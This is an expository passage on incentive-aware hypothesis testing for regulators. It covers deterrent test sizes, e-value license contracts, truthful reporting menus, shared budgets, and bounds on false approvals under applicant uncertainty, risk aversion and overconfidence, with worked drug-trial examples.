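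An uncertain applicant runs a trial if its average gain, over everything it thinks possible, exceeds the cost:

∫ b(θ) × A(θ) dπ(θ) > c.

The regulator must now also worry about a product that is probably bad and would be harmful on average if it went to trial, but that might still attract an applicant who hopes it will turn out well.

Proposition 5 rules this out under two conditions. First, the applicant's gain b(θ) must be concave, meaning that each equal improvement in quality adds no more to the gain than the one before. Constant gains and gains that rise linearly both qualify. Second, each equal improvement in quality must raise the probability of approval by no larger a percentage than the one before. Normal and exponential data satisfy this second condition.

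The proof compares the applicant's profit from a product, b(θ) × A(θ) − c, with the public's payoff, θ × A(θ). Under the fully deterrent test, a product with zero effect gives both sides zero. For bad products, the two conditions make the applicant lose a lot relative to the harm done to the public. For good products, the applicant gains relatively little compared with the public. There is then a single positive number r₀ such that

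applicant's profit ≤ r₀ × public's payoff

for every θ. This survives averaging over any prior. If the public expects to lose from a trial, the applicant must expect to lose as well. (Tetenov's full proof also covers applicants who see the results and decide that they no longer want approval.)

It follows that the fully deterrent test is still minimax and admissible when applicants are uncertain (Proposition 6). The regulator still needs to know only c and b(0), and nothing about what applicants believe.

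Good applicants pay for this protection, however. Suppose that the trial costs $5 million, approval is worth $100 million, and a product has an effect of either 1 or −1. The public expects to benefit from a trial if the chance of a good product is above about 1.6%, because the 5% test catches nearly all of the bad ones. The applicant needs a chance of about 18% before the trial pays. Between those figures, companies give up on products that the public would have liked them to try. (The public's payoff here doesn't include the cost of the trial.)

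If the applicant's gain isn't concave, the protection can fail. Tetenov gives a counterexample in which approval is worth 0 for a product with an effect of −1, 1 for a neutral product, and 10 for a product with an effect of 1. The trial costs ½, so the fully deterrent test has a size of 50% and approves any product with an estimate above zero. Now take an applicant who thinks that its product has a 90% chance of being bad and a 10% chance of being good. A good product passes 84% of the time and a bad one 16%. The applicant expects

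0.1 × 10 × 0.841 − 0.5 ≈ 0.341,

and the public expects

0.1 × 0.841 − 0.9 × 0.159 ≈ −0.059.

The applicant runs the trial because a 10% chance of a large gain more than covers the cost. It isn't deceiving anyone, and it would be pleased to learn that its product is good. But success is worth ten times as much to the applicant as a neutral product, while a bad product that gets approved costs it nothing beyond the trial. For the public, the benefit of a good product and the harm of a bad one are equal in size.

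The regulator can make harmful gambles unprofitable for applicants with these payoffs by reducing the test's size from 50% to about 27%. But to calculate the 27%, the regulator has to know how steeply the applicant's gain rises with quality, as well as what approval of a neutral product is worth. That requires much more information, particularly in markets where the best product takes most of the sales. Tetenov says it is unclear how far his result extends beyond the conditions he assumes.

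### Applicants who design their own trials

The applicant may also choose how large a trial to run, which can undo the deterrent if the regulator keeps one fixed threshold. Suppose patients cost $50,000 each, approval is worth $100 million, and any product with p < 0.05 wins approval. A null applicant can enroll ten patients for $500,000 and still pass 5% of the time, for an expected profit of $4.5 million. Tetenov avoids this by tying the threshold to what the applicant spent. A $500,000 trial would then have to meet a 0.5% threshold, so a null applicant would no longer expect to profit from it.

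*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies applicants who face an announced p-value threshold and choose a sample size by weighing the cost of more data against the expected benefit. A looser threshold can lead to smaller trials. According to the paper, it can also lower an applicant's chance of passing, depending on how costs rise with sample size. But the chance of passing can also rise when the trial shrinks. For example, at $50,000 per patient, with normally distributed data and a true effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, loosening the threshold from 5% to 10% cuts the most profitable trial from about 665 patients to about 540 but raises the chance of passing from 82% to 85%.

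Tying the test's size to the trial's cost keeps null applicants out, but it may not lead good applicants to the trial that the public would prefer. Suppose a company can choose between a $5 million trial with a 5% test and a $20 million trial with four times as many patients and a 20% test. If its product is excellent, with an effect three times the small trial's standard error, it will pass the small trial 91% of the time and the large one almost always. The extra nine percentage points are worth only $9 million to the company and cost $15 million, so it will choose the small trial, although the public would rather have the large one.

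Making the small trial's test stricter, to push companies towards the large one, can lead some companies to run no trial at all. Consider a company whose product has a 10% chance of having an effect of 3 and a 90% chance of having an effect of −1. It expects to make $4.5 million from the small trial and to lose about $10 million on the large one. If a stricter test makes the small trial unprofitable, the company gives up, and the public loses a trial worth 0.27 to it on average. Tetenov uses companies like this one in Proposition 9 to show that the cost-based rule is admissible, meaning that any change to it would make some applicant's trial worth less to the public. The proposition assumes that there are two possible trials, the more expensive one is more precise and costs less than half the value of approval, the data are normal, and approval is worth the same for every product. In his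 2017 slides, Tetenov leaves open whether the rule is also admissible for every menu of trials, or whether a regulator should always discourage some designs.

The rule that approves anyone who spends $100 million, whatever the data, works only if approval is worth more than that for good products and less for bad ones. Tetenov adds a version for when approval is worth the same $100 million to everyone. In that version, the regulator almost automatically approves applicants who spend heavily, and the test has only a small effect on the outcome.

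For instance, suppose the regulator approves 99% of applications automatically and the other 1% only if the estimate is above zero. If the required spending is $99.5 million, the maker of a product with an effect of 2 expects a profit of about $480,000, and the maker of one with an effect of −1 expects a loss of about $340,000. Makers of bad products therefore don't apply, and good products are approved nearly every time. (Tetenov sets the spending at the full $100 million, but then the good applicant would lose money too.)

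A sensible agency would not adopt this rule. If approval turned out to be worth $100.5 million instead of $100 million, it would become profitable to submit bad products, and the regulator would approve 99% of them. If an ordinary test is slightly too loose, the only bad products worth submitting are those just below the requirement, and the regulator refuses most of them.

Spending can also reveal only what the applicant already knows. Suppose a company believes its product has a 60% chance of having an effect of 1 and a 40% chance of having an effect of −1, with approval worth $120 million or $80 million respectively. It expects $104 million from approval, so it spends the $100 million, wins approval and gives the public 0.20 on average. With a $15 million trial and a 15% test, the public gets about 0.28, because the data screen out nearly all of the bad products that the company couldn't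 recognize.

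## Contracts that reward strength of evidence

In the setup so far, the regulator either approves a product in full or refuses it. To choose the size of the test, it must also know what approval is worth to the applicant. Applicants would like to understate this figure, because a lower one gets them an easier test. In a paper first posted in 2022, Bates and colleagues propose a scheme in which applicants with stronger evidence may earn more and the regulator doesn't need to know the size of their market.

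### A menu of licenses

They call the scheme a statistical contract. It works as follows:

1. The regulator announces a menu of license functions. Each function f assigns a sum of money to every possible trial result.
2. The applicant, who knows the quality θ of its product, picks one function or walks away.
3. If it stays, it pays C for a trial, which produces a result Z.
4. It receives a license to earn up to f(Z) from its product.

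An ordinary test corresponds to one such function, which assigns zero below the cut-off and the whole market above it.

A contract is incentive-aligned if no null applicant can expect to earn back more than the cost of the trial, whichever function it picks. Writing E_θ for the average over trial results when the product has quality θ, this means

E_θ[f(Z)] ≤ C for every bad θ and every f on the menu.

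Dividing by C gives

E_θ[f(Z) / C] ≤ 1 for every bad θ.

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. The second line restates this definition, so the license functions that deter null applicants are exactly the e-values multiplied by C.

One can think of an e-value as the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a big payout is evidence that the null is false. The chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 5% under the null, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1.

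The table shows three license functions for a $10 million trial with a normally distributed result Z, measured in standard errors. The last two multiply C by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is under a stated effect m than under no effect. This ratio is exp(mZ − m²/2).

| Trial result | 5% test | Likelihood ratio, effect of 1 | Likelihood ratio, effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
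| 0 | 0 | $6m | $1.4m |
| 1 | 0 | $16m | $10m |
| 2 | $200m | $45m | $74m |
| 3 | $200m | $122m | $546m |
| Average if the true effect is 0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Average if the true effect is 1 | $52m | $27m | $74m |

Under each of the three licenses, the maker of a product with no effect earns $10 million on average, the same amount it paid. Bates and colleagues assume that a maker expecting only to break even will not apply.

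### Which menu to offer

The regulator in this model has no prior over the quality of potential applicants. It gains from licensing good products and loses from licensing bad ones, and a larger license never reduces the gain or the loss. A menu is maximin optimal if no other menu has a higher worst-case payoff across all mixes of good and bad products. This is the minimax criterion stated for payoffs.

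Under Theorem 1, a menu is maximin optimal if and only if it is incentive-aligned. An incentive-aligned menu keeps null applicants out, which guarantees the regulator a payoff of at least zero, and no menu can guarantee more. A test below the deterrence level is minimax for the same reason.

For the converse, suppose that one type of null applicant can profit from some license on the menu. If a fraction π of potential applicants are of this type, the regulator's average payoff is

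π × (average loss from a null applicant) + (1 − π) × (average gain from a good one).

The gain from a good product has an upper limit. As π approaches 1, the second term therefore vanishes, and only the loss remains.

Many menus are incentive-aligned, including one that never grants anyone a license. Theorem 2 shows that the best menu offers every incentive-aligned license, under the further assumption that the regulator's payoff from a good product is linear in the size of the license. Linearity means that each extra million dollars of permitted profit does the public the same amount of good.

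Only applicants with good products enter, and each picks the license with the highest expected value. If the public's benefit is proportional to that value, the license the applicant prefers is also best for the regulator. Removing options from the menu can then only force some applicants to choose a license that is worse for both.

The regulator can offer an infinite menu without listing every option. It can ask the applicant to propose a function before the trial and then check that a null applicant's average license would not exceed C.

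Bates and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that a drug's profit should rise with its effectiveness and the scale of its distribution, so health benefits may grow roughly in line with profit. That seems reasonable when a company earns more by treating more patients, but the argument fails when the extra profit comes from a higher price.

Suppose a $200 million license lets a company reach every patient who needs its drug, and a $500 million license only lets it charge more. The drug has an effect of 1 and the trial costs $10 million. If the regulator offers the full menu, the company will prefer a 15% chance of $500 million, worth $73 million on average, to a 26% chance of $200 million, worth $52 million. Patients would be better off with the 26% chance. The regulator should therefore remove licenses above $200 million from the menu, and the menu will still be incentive-aligned and maximin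 optimal.

Without linearity, the full menu still attracts the most good applicants and gives them the largest expected licenses. Bates and colleagues expect both to be reasonable stand-ins for public benefit, but they don't prove that the full menu is best in this case.

### The classical test returns

Suppose the most that the applicant could ever earn from its product is R, the size of its market. A license above R is then worth no more than R. If the null hypothesis is a single value, such as zero effect, the applicant wants to maximize

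E[min(f(Z), R)], averaged over results for its own product,

while keeping a null applicant's average license at or below C.

Dividing everything by R gives the ratio φ = f/R, which lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a probability of approval. The applicant then maximizes the chance of approval for its own product, subject to a null product having a chance of at most C/R. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem of maximizing power at a fixed size. The solution is to approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off, set so that a null product passes with probability C/R.

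Bates and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that an applicant who could have asked for a finely graded license chooses an all-or-nothing test whose size is the deterrence level. For normal data, this is also Tetenov's fully deterrent test, but the applicant, rather than the regulator, sets the size, using its private knowledge of its market.

A numerical example shows why the applicant has no reason to lie about its market. For a drug with an effect of 1, a market of $200 million and a trial that costs $10 million, the best choice is a $200 million license with a 5% test, which is worth $52 million on average. If the company acts as though its market were $500 million, it gets a 2% test and can't use most of the license, so the expected value falls to $29 million. If it acts as though the market were $100 million, it gets an easier 10% test but can earn only $100 million, so the expected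 value is $39 million.

Only the size of the market limits how extreme a license the applicant will choose. If the market were unlimited, the same company would expect $115 million from a 0.5% test with a $2 billion license and $183 million from a 0.1% test with a $10 billion license, so it would keep choosing a smaller chance of a larger license.

Bates and colleagues compare the contract to a fixed 5% test when good drugs have an effect of 1 and bad ones have no effect. They consider a small market worth five times the trial's cost and a large one worth fifty times that cost.

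| | R = 5C | R = 50C |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test under the contract | 20% | 2% |
| Null applicant's expected profit under the fixed 5% test | −0.75C | +1.5C |
| Chance of approval for a good drug, fixed 5% test | 26% | 26% |
| Chance of approval for a good drug, contract | 56% | 15% |

In the small market, null applicants stay away under either rule, so the 5% test only keeps good drugs from the public. The contract approves more than twice as many good drugs and is better whatever the mix of potential applicants.

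In the large market, the 5% test attracts null applicants, while the contract keeps them out but also approves fewer good drugs. Which rule is better depends on the ratio of bad drugs to good ones. Bates and colleagues take their estimates of benefits and harms from Isakov and colleagues. For a severe disease, approving a good drug does ten times as much good as approving a bad one does harm; for a milder disease, it does four-sevenths as much. With these values, the contract beats the 5% test if there are more than about 23 bad drugs for every good one in the severe case, or more than about 1.3 in the milder case. The 5% test does net harm above about 52 bad drugs per good one in the severe case and about 3 in the milder case.

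So the guarantee in Theorem 1 can lead to worse decisions. For a severe disease, a regulator who is confident that there are only ten bad drugs for each good one would do better with the 5% test, even though null applicants would profit from it.

Applicants don't always choose an all-or-nothing test. In an appendix, Bates and colleagues work out the choice of an applicant for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last. If the applicant values a license by the square root of its amount and has a product with an effect of 1, it picks the likelihood-ratio license for an effect of 2, the last column of the first table. For a $10 million trial, it values that license as much as a guaranteed $27 million, and the best all-or-nothing license only as much as a guaranteed $16 million. The full menu therefore lets small or cautious companies reduce their risk in a way that a fixed test doesn't.

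### Regulators that don't cap profits

One objection to these contracts is that regulators rarely limit how much companies may earn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't cap prices or profits, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge when they examine whether its approval standards deter null applicants. Shi and colleagues model a regulator who can approve or refuse an application but can't adjust the applicant's reward. This fits current practice better, but the regulator must again estimate what approval is worth in order to find the deterrence level.

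Bates and colleagues reply that a license cap need not hurt good applicants much, because e-values tend to grow exponentially with the amount of data. In their simulation, where the true effect is a fifth of a standard deviation per patient, the typical e-value reaches 5 after about 80 patients and 50 after about 196. Doubling the second trial to 392 patients raises it to about 2,500, far more than the company needs for a market worth 50 times the cost of the original trial.

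A company facing this choice would pay for the larger trial. Suppose the cost is proportional to the number of patients. With 196 patients, the contract sets the size of the test at 2%, and the drug passes 77% of the time. With 392 patients, the trial costs twice as much, so the size rises to 4%, and the drug passes 99% of the time. The company's expected profit rises from about 38 to 47 times the cost of the smaller trial.

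This answers the worry that the cap would punish success, but the regulator still needs the power to enforce it. Suppose a null applicant with a $1 billion market asks for a $100 million license. If its trial costs $10 million, it is tested at the 10% level. It breaks even on average if the regulator enforces the cap, but expects a profit of $90 million if it can sell without limit after approval. The cap may never constrain honest applicants with well-understood markets, but without it, dishonest applicants could all claim to have small markets.

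A regulator might limit the scope of a license instead of its profits. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) extend these contracts to evidence that arrives over time, and they suggest that the reward could be the breadth of a market authorization. A drug agency could grant conditional approval on early results and widen it as more data came in.

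Take a hypothetical $10 million trial of a drug whose nationwide market is worth $500 million and whose market in one region is worth $50 million. An all-or-nothing contract would use a 2% test for the national license. The agency could instead set two cut-offs, so that a drug with no effect wins the national license 1% of the time and the regional one 10% of the time. A null applicant then expects

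0.01 × 500 + 0.10 × 50 = 10,

which is just the cost of the trial.

A drug with an effect of 1 now has a 9% chance of a national license and a 32% chance of a regional one. The chance that at least some patients get it is therefore 41%, compared with 15% under the all-or-nothing contract. The company expects to earn less, about $62 million instead of $73 million, so it wouldn't choose this license from the full menu unless it disliked risk. An agency that cares more about reaching some patients than about reaching all of them might prefer this license.

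Unlike the original contract, the two-tier rule requires the agency to know what each license is worth. If the regional market turned out to be worth $150 million, a null applicant would expect a profit of $10 million. If a company applies because it mistakenly believes a useless drug works, the two-tier rule gives that drug some access to patients 11% of the time, compared with 2% under the all-or-nothing rule.

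### Getting applicants to state what they know

Good applicants choose well for themselves when offered the full menu, but the regulator may also want to know how good they think their products are. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) design menus in which each applicant reports a private probability about its product. The report determines the test threshold, the reward for approval and the cost of the experiment.

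Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, keeps the cost fixed and asks the applicant to state the size of the effect before the trial. The difficulty is that the data also depend on nuisance parameters, which affect the trial's results but not whether the product is good. The main example is how much results vary between patients.

Paying applicants the likelihood ratio for the effect they claim would fail, because every applicant with a good product would make the largest claim allowed. In the first table, a company whose product has an effect of 1 expects $27 million if it claims an effect of 1, $74 million if it claims 2, and about $200 million if it claims 3.

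Asking applicants to state the variability as well makes things worse, because applicants with useless products can then profit by understating it. Suppose a useless product's results have a standard deviation of 1, and its maker claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The likelihood-ratio license then pays 1.55 times the cost of the trial on average, for an expected profit of about $5.5 million on a $10 million trial.

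Ramdas's solution for normally distributed data is to reward accuracy. For a claimed effect m, the license is C multiplied by

1 + η × [K(Z − m) − K(Z)].

Here K is a bell-shaped function with a height of 1 at zero, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the applicant can gain or lose. The applicant earns more if the result is near its claim and less if the result is near zero. Since K is symmetric, the best claim is the true effect however variable the data are, so neither the applicant nor the regulator needs to know the variability.

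Suppose η is 0.9, the trial costs $10 million, and both the bump and the data have a standard deviation of 1. A company whose product has a true effect of 1 expects to make $1.4 million if it truthfully claims 1, break even if it claims 2, and lose $2.6 million if it claims 3. A company whose product has no effect expects to lose $1.4 million if it claims 1.

The license is always between $1 million and $19 million, so even a company with an excellent drug can't double its money. Ramdas therefore mixes in a second e-value that depends on the number of positive observations, not on the claim. If ten observations are all positive, this e-value is 186. Adding it doesn't change which claim is best, but it reduces the reward for honesty. If it gets half the weight, lying costs the company half as much.

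Ramdas also shows what such contracts can achieve without assuming normal data. If outcomes can't fall below a known level, two independent observations are enough to get applicants to report their true mean, even if nothing else is known about the distribution. With one observation, this is impossible unless the regulator uses licenses that it could make more generous without attracting null applicants. All other licenses pay in proportion to the result, at different rates, and every good applicant prefers the highest rate. With two observations, the expected product of the results is the square of the true mean, so applicants with different means prefer different licenses.

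No contract of this kind can deter null applicants without also driving away good ones unless the regulator can put some limit on how bad a single outcome can be. For example, a bad product might be identical to a good one except for a one-in-a-million chance of a harm large enough to make it bad on average. A trial with 1,000 patients would miss the harm 99.9% of the time, so any license that is clearly profitable for the good product is also profitable for the bad one.

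Truthful reporting also depends on assumptions that the basic deterrence result doesn't need. Ramdas assumes that applicants care only about the average payout, that the cost doesn't depend on the claim, and that the applicant can collect the full reward. The last assumption is a problem for profit licenses, since a company may not sell enough to use its whole license. The paper is a recent preprint, and Ramdas discloses that he used GPT extensively to develop initial ideas. Readers can check the result for the bell-shaped contract in a few lines of algebra, but the longer proofs deserve more caution until others have checked them.

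### When applicants share a budget

Licensing one company's drug usually doesn't reduce what the regulator can offer another, but giving one applicant more grant money, investment or advertising space leaves less for the others. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) considers several applicants who each pay to produce evidence and then share a fixed budget. Its examples include a large drug company choosing which start-ups to fund and a platform dividing user traffic among advertisers.

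Deterrence still requires that no null applicant can expect to receive more than its cost. The funder may also want to limit the average share of the money that goes to null applicants. Neither condition implies the other. For example, if nine null applicants and one good one each pay the same cost and the funder refunds them all, no null applicant profits, but 90% of the money goes to null applicants.

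To control both, the funder multiplies each applicant's cost by its e-value to set the maximum that applicant could receive. Under the simplest rule, the funder pays every applicant its maximum if these maximums add up to at least the total cost of entry divided by the target share, and otherwise pays nobody. If the total exceeds the budget, the funder scales all payments down. More selective rules pay only the applicants with stronger evidence.

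In one example, three applicants each pay 1 unit and have e-values of 8, 20 and 18. The funder has a budget of 40 and wants no more than 10% of the money to go to null applicants on average. The e-values add up to 46, which is above the required 30. Under the simplest rule, the funder pays all three applicants, scaling the amounts down to about 7, 17 and 16 to fit the budget. Under a more selective rule, the funder drops the weakest applicant and pays the others 20 and 18. Under the most selective rule, the funder pays them 20 and 10, stopping once the total reaches 30.

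Competition gives good applicants a new reason to stay out. Suppose two applicants have good products, one with an effect of 1 standard deviation per observation and the other with an effect of 2. After ten observations, their typical e-values are about 150 and 3.3 million. The first applicant has strong evidence by any ordinary standard, yet it receives about $4,500 of a $100 million budget, and it wouldn't have entered if it had foreseen this.

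The paper proposes capping each e-value at a fixed level. The cap only lowers the amounts, so null applicants still can't profit. In the example, if both applicants pay the same cost and collect enough data to reach the cap, each gets about half the budget.

An applicant can then judge whether to enter without predicting its rivals' results. Suppose two applicants each pay $10 million to compete for $100 million, the target share is 10%, and the funder caps e-values at 20. Entry is profitable for an applicant with more than a 20% chance of reaching the cap. However, the funder no longer distinguishes between good and excellent products once both reach the cap.

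## What an application reveals about the share of false approvals

Most regulators can't cap a company's profits or offer it a menu of contracts, but even a regulator with only a pass-or-fail test can learn something from a company's decision to apply. Trials are expensive, so a company that pays for one must think its product has some chance of approval. In their work on contracts, Bates and colleagues assumed that applicants know how good their products are. Their paper *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* allows applicants to be unsure and shows that the decision to apply limits the share of false approvals, even if the regulator has no prior of its own.

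### Trials have to pay for themselves

Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $5 million for a trial, approval is worth $100 million, and the regulator uses a 2.5% test. Together the companies spend $5 billion, so they need at least 50 approvals to break even. If all 1,000 products were bad, the test would approve at most 25 on average. At least 25 of the 50 approvals must therefore come from good products, so no more than half of the approved products are bad.

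The same reasoning works for any trial cost C, gain from approval R and test size α. Applicants need an average approval probability of at least C/R, and bad products can contribute at most α of it. The share of false approvals is therefore at most

α ÷ (C/R) = αR/C.

A regulator who wants at most 10% of approvals to be false can set the test's size at a tenth of the deterrence level, C/R. For drug trials, Bates and colleagues suggest about a quarter of the deterrence level, which keeps the share below 25%. They accept a share that high because they think refusing effective drugs usually harms society more than approving ineffective ones.

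### The limit for a single applicant

Let q be the probability that a company gives to its own product being bad. A bad product passes with probability α at most, and a good one with probability 1 at most. The company's chance of approval is therefore no higher than

qα + (1 − q).

A company that cares only about expected profit applies only if its chance of approval is at least C/R. Rearranging gives

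q ≤ (1 − C/R) / (1 − α).

This is what the application reveals before anyone has seen any data. The posterior after approval is

P(bad | approved) = P(bad and approved) / P(approved).

The numerator is at most qα and the denominator is at least C/R, so

P(bad | approved) ≤ (αR/C) × (1 − C/R) / (1 − α).

Bates and colleagues state only the first factor, αR/C, because they replace qα with α in their proof. Shi and colleagues added the second factor in 2024. This factor is below 1 whenever the size is below the deterrence level, but it makes little difference when both are small. The table uses a deterrence level of 5%.

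| Size of the test | Highest chance of a bad product before the trial | Highest chance after approval | Simpler limit, αR/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1.25% | 96.2% | 24% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 97.4% | 49% | 50% |
| 4.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The regulator learns very little from the application itself. Under a 2.5% test, a company may apply even though it thinks there is a 97% chance that its product is bad. The trial then screens out nearly all the bad products. When the test's size equals the deterrence level, a company may apply even if it is certain that its product is bad, so the regulator learns nothing from the application.

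### From an error rate to a posterior

Capping a test's false positive rate doesn't by itself limit the share of approvals that are false. That share reached 56% under the 5% test in the opening example. If companies applied regardless of their chances of approval, every applicant might have a bad product, in which case every approval would be false.

A company won't pay for a trial unless its chance of approval is at least C/R, the trial's cost divided by the reward for approval. A bad product is approved with probability at most α, so if α is below C/R, a company applies only if it believes its product might be good. This self-selection gives the regulator a guarantee about the posterior probability that an approved product is bad. Such a guarantee would normally require the regulator to have a prior, but here it relies on the applicant's prior, and the regulator needs to know only C and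 R.

The guarantee is a worst case, and the true share of false approvals can be much lower. Bates and colleagues give an example in which a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. In it, 1% of potential applicants have promising products, each with an 80% chance of being good, and the rest know their products are bad. A good product has an effect of one standard error.

Companies with promising products start to apply when the test's size is just above 0.05%, and the others join them at 1%. Just below 1%, only about 2.6% of approved products are bad, although the upper limit on that share is close to 100%. At 1%, the share jumps to about 93%. A regulator who doesn't know the mix of potential applicants can't tell how close the true share is to the limit.

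Shi and colleagues show that the regulator can't improve on the limit much without learning more about the applicants. They simulate 20 types of applicant with different degrees of confidence. As the test loosens, each new type that enters makes up 99% of those applying. At the test sizes where new types enter, the true share of false approvals stays within 0.2 percentage points of the limit.

The limit they use here includes the test's power, β, against good products:

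(αR/C) × (β − C/R) / (β − α).

With a deterrence level of 5% and a test at the 2.5% significance level, the limit on the share of false approvals is 48% if power is 80%, but 33% if power is 10%. At 10% power, a company won't apply unless it thinks its product has at least a one-in-three chance of being good. An application therefore shows more confidence when the trial is weak, but a trial with 10% power also rejects nine in ten good products.

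The guarantee covers approved products as a group. A product that only just passes may be much more likely to be bad. For example, suppose good products have an effect of four standard errors, the size is 0.5% and the deterrence level is 5%. If every applicant is only just confident enough to apply, about 9.5% of approved products are bad, but a product exactly at the cut-off has a 66% chance of being bad. Bates and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions would give a similar guarantee for individual results.

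### A little hope defeats a test near the deterrence level

A test with a size below the deterrence level keeps out bad products when applicants know the quality of their products, but it may not when they are unsure. Suppose the deterrence level is 5%, the test has a size of 4.9%, and a good product is certain to pass. A company will then apply if it thinks its product has even a 0.11% chance of being good. If most applicants' products have a chance this low, nearly all approved products are bad.

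Shi and colleagues therefore find that a minimax regulator usually needs a stricter test. They suppose that every good product approved brings the public a gain of ω₁ and every bad one a loss of ω₀. Approvals help the public on average only if the chance that an approved product is bad is at most

ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₀).

A test is minimax exactly when the upper limit on the share of approvals that are false is no higher than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from approving a good product and L is the loss from approving a bad one. When the deterrence level is 5% and a good product might be certain to pass, the largest acceptable size is about 2.6% if the gain and the loss are equal, and about 0.5% if the loss is nine times the gain.

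Tetenov reached a different answer for uncertain applicants because he measured harm by the size of the product's effect. In his model, a bad product has nearly a 5% chance of passing only if its effect is just below zero, so approving it does almost no harm. The stricter test makes more sense if seriously harmful products can pass almost as often as harmless ones, perhaps because the trial measures benefits better than side effects.

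A regulator could also learn each applicant's value of q, rather than only an upper limit on it, by replacing the single test with a menu like those in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*. In one example, applicants' chances of having a bad product range from 30% to 70%, and the regulator wants 25% of approvals to be false. The most confident applicants get a test with a 74% false positive rate, and the least confident get one with a 2% rate. If the regulator controls the rewards as well as the fees, the menu can cost it almost nothing more than offering everyone the same contract.

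These menus require the regulator to know the test's power. The share of false approvals can be well above the target if good products have smaller effects than the regulator assumed, but in the paper's simulations the excess is negligible if the effects are larger. The paper therefore recommends designing the menu around the smallest plausible effect.

### Applicants who dislike risk

Risk aversion makes an application more revealing, because a cautious company needs more confidence before it will pay for a trial. Shi and colleagues measure this using the company's utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. If approval is worth the same for good and bad products, their limit has the same form as before, but C/R is replaced by

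(utility lost through refusal) / (utility of approval − utility of refusal).

For the earlier company with $20 million and logarithmic utility, this ratio is about 23%, compared with 5% for a risk-neutral company. Under a 2.5% test, the limit on the share of false approvals falls from 49% to about 9%. For a company with $1 billion, the limit falls only to 44%.

Shi and colleagues also simulate companies that start with wealth of 20 and pay 10 for a trial. The companies value wealth w in proportion to w^(1−γ), where a higher γ means a company is more risk-averse. The table shows the formula's results for these companies, allowing for the possibility that a good product is certain to pass.

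| Attitude to risk | Deterrence level if approval is worth 25 | Deterrence level if approval is worth 100 | Limit under a 5% test, approval worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (γ = 0) | 40% | 10% | 47% |
| Slightly averse (γ = 0.35) | 45% | 15% | 29% |
| Strongly averse (γ = 0.7) | 51% | 22% | 19% |

When the value of approval quadruples, the deterrence level of a risk-neutral company falls by three-quarters. For a strongly risk-averse company it falls by a little over half, because the extra money matters less to it. Large markets therefore threaten the guarantee less when companies are risk-averse.

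To use these figures, the regulator must know each company's wealth and attitude to risk. It will set too loose a test if it overestimates their caution, and may drive everyone away if it underestimates it. For example, when approval is worth 25 and good products have an effect of one standard error, a risk-neutral company that is sure its product is good will apply under a 12% test, but a strongly risk-averse one won't. A regulator who knows only that applicants dislike risk can safely use αR/C, since a cautious company won't apply unless it expects at least to break even.

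Shi and colleagues also let the value of approval depend on quality. A bad drug may earn less than a good one because insurers won't pay for it or patients sue. This lowers the limit less than one might expect. Suppose approval is worth $100 million for a good product and nothing for a bad one, the trial costs $5 million, and the test passes 2.5% of bad products. No company would knowingly submit a bad product, but a company with a 5% chance of having a good one would break even if good products always passed. If all applicants were like this, 32% of approved products would be bad.

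The theorems exclude applicants who like risk, and for them the limit can fail badly. An example is the earlier company with $20 million that values money by its square and faces a $10 million trial for approval worth $200 million. Under a 0.5% test, the usual limit on the share of false approvals is about 10%, but this company will apply with such poor prospects that up to 73% of approvals could be false.

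### Overconfident applicants

So far, we have assumed that applicants may be unsure about their products but assign correct probabilities. Suppose instead that every product has a 1% chance of being good. Nine companies in ten think the chance is zero, and one in ten thinks it is 10%. The average estimate is right, but only the overconfident companies apply.

Suppose a trial costs $5 million, approval is worth $100 million, and the test has a size of 0.5% and a power of 80%. If 1,000 overconfident companies apply, the regulator approves about eight good products and five bad ones. False approvals then make up 38% of all approvals, almost four times the limit of 10%.

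These companies also lose money, spending $5 billion on trials and earning about $1.3 billion from approvals. Bates and colleagues' second theorem connects this loss to the false approvals. It shows that if applicants at least break even as a group, on average, the share of false approvals is still at most αR/C, whatever the applicants believe. The calculation with 1,000 companies at the start of this section didn't depend on their beliefs either.

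The result extends to applicants who lose money. If approvals repay only a fraction f of what applicants spend on trials, the limit becomes αR/(fC). In the example, approvals repay about 26% of the cost, so the limit rises from 10% to about 39%. Mild overconfidence has little effect, since the limit rises only to 11% if approvals repay 90% of the cost.

Bates and colleagues argue that drug companies can't be systematically losing money on trials, because they stay in business. Their sales also have to pay for research and other operating costs, so trials should earn back more than they cost. This is good evidence against widespread overconfidence among established companies, but I would not extend it to every group of applicants.

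 A profitable industry can contain a large group of applicants who lose money.

Suppose, alongside the 1,000 overconfident companies, ten others with excellent drugs each spend $50 million on a trial and win approval worth $1 billion. The deterrence level is 5% for everyone, and the industry as a whole profits by about $5.8 billion. Yet five of the 23 approved drugs, or 22%, are bad. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes all applicants have the same costs and gains. A regulator would have to check whether trials pay for themselves within each group of similar products, and it might have to wait years for the sales figures.

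Menus make overconfidence more dangerous because the applicant's belief determines which test it takes. In the example with sizes from 2% to 74%, a company that thinks its product has a 30% chance of being bad, when the true chance is 70%, chooses the 74% test. Among approvals for companies like it, 65% are false, compared with a target of 25%.

### Applicants who gain from the trial itself

Bates and colleagues assume that a refused applicant loses the whole cost of its trial. But a trial may benefit the company whatever the regulator decides. The data may help it develop another product, or a public grant may cover part of the cost. If this benefit is G, the company risks only C − G, and the simple limit becomes αR/(C − G).

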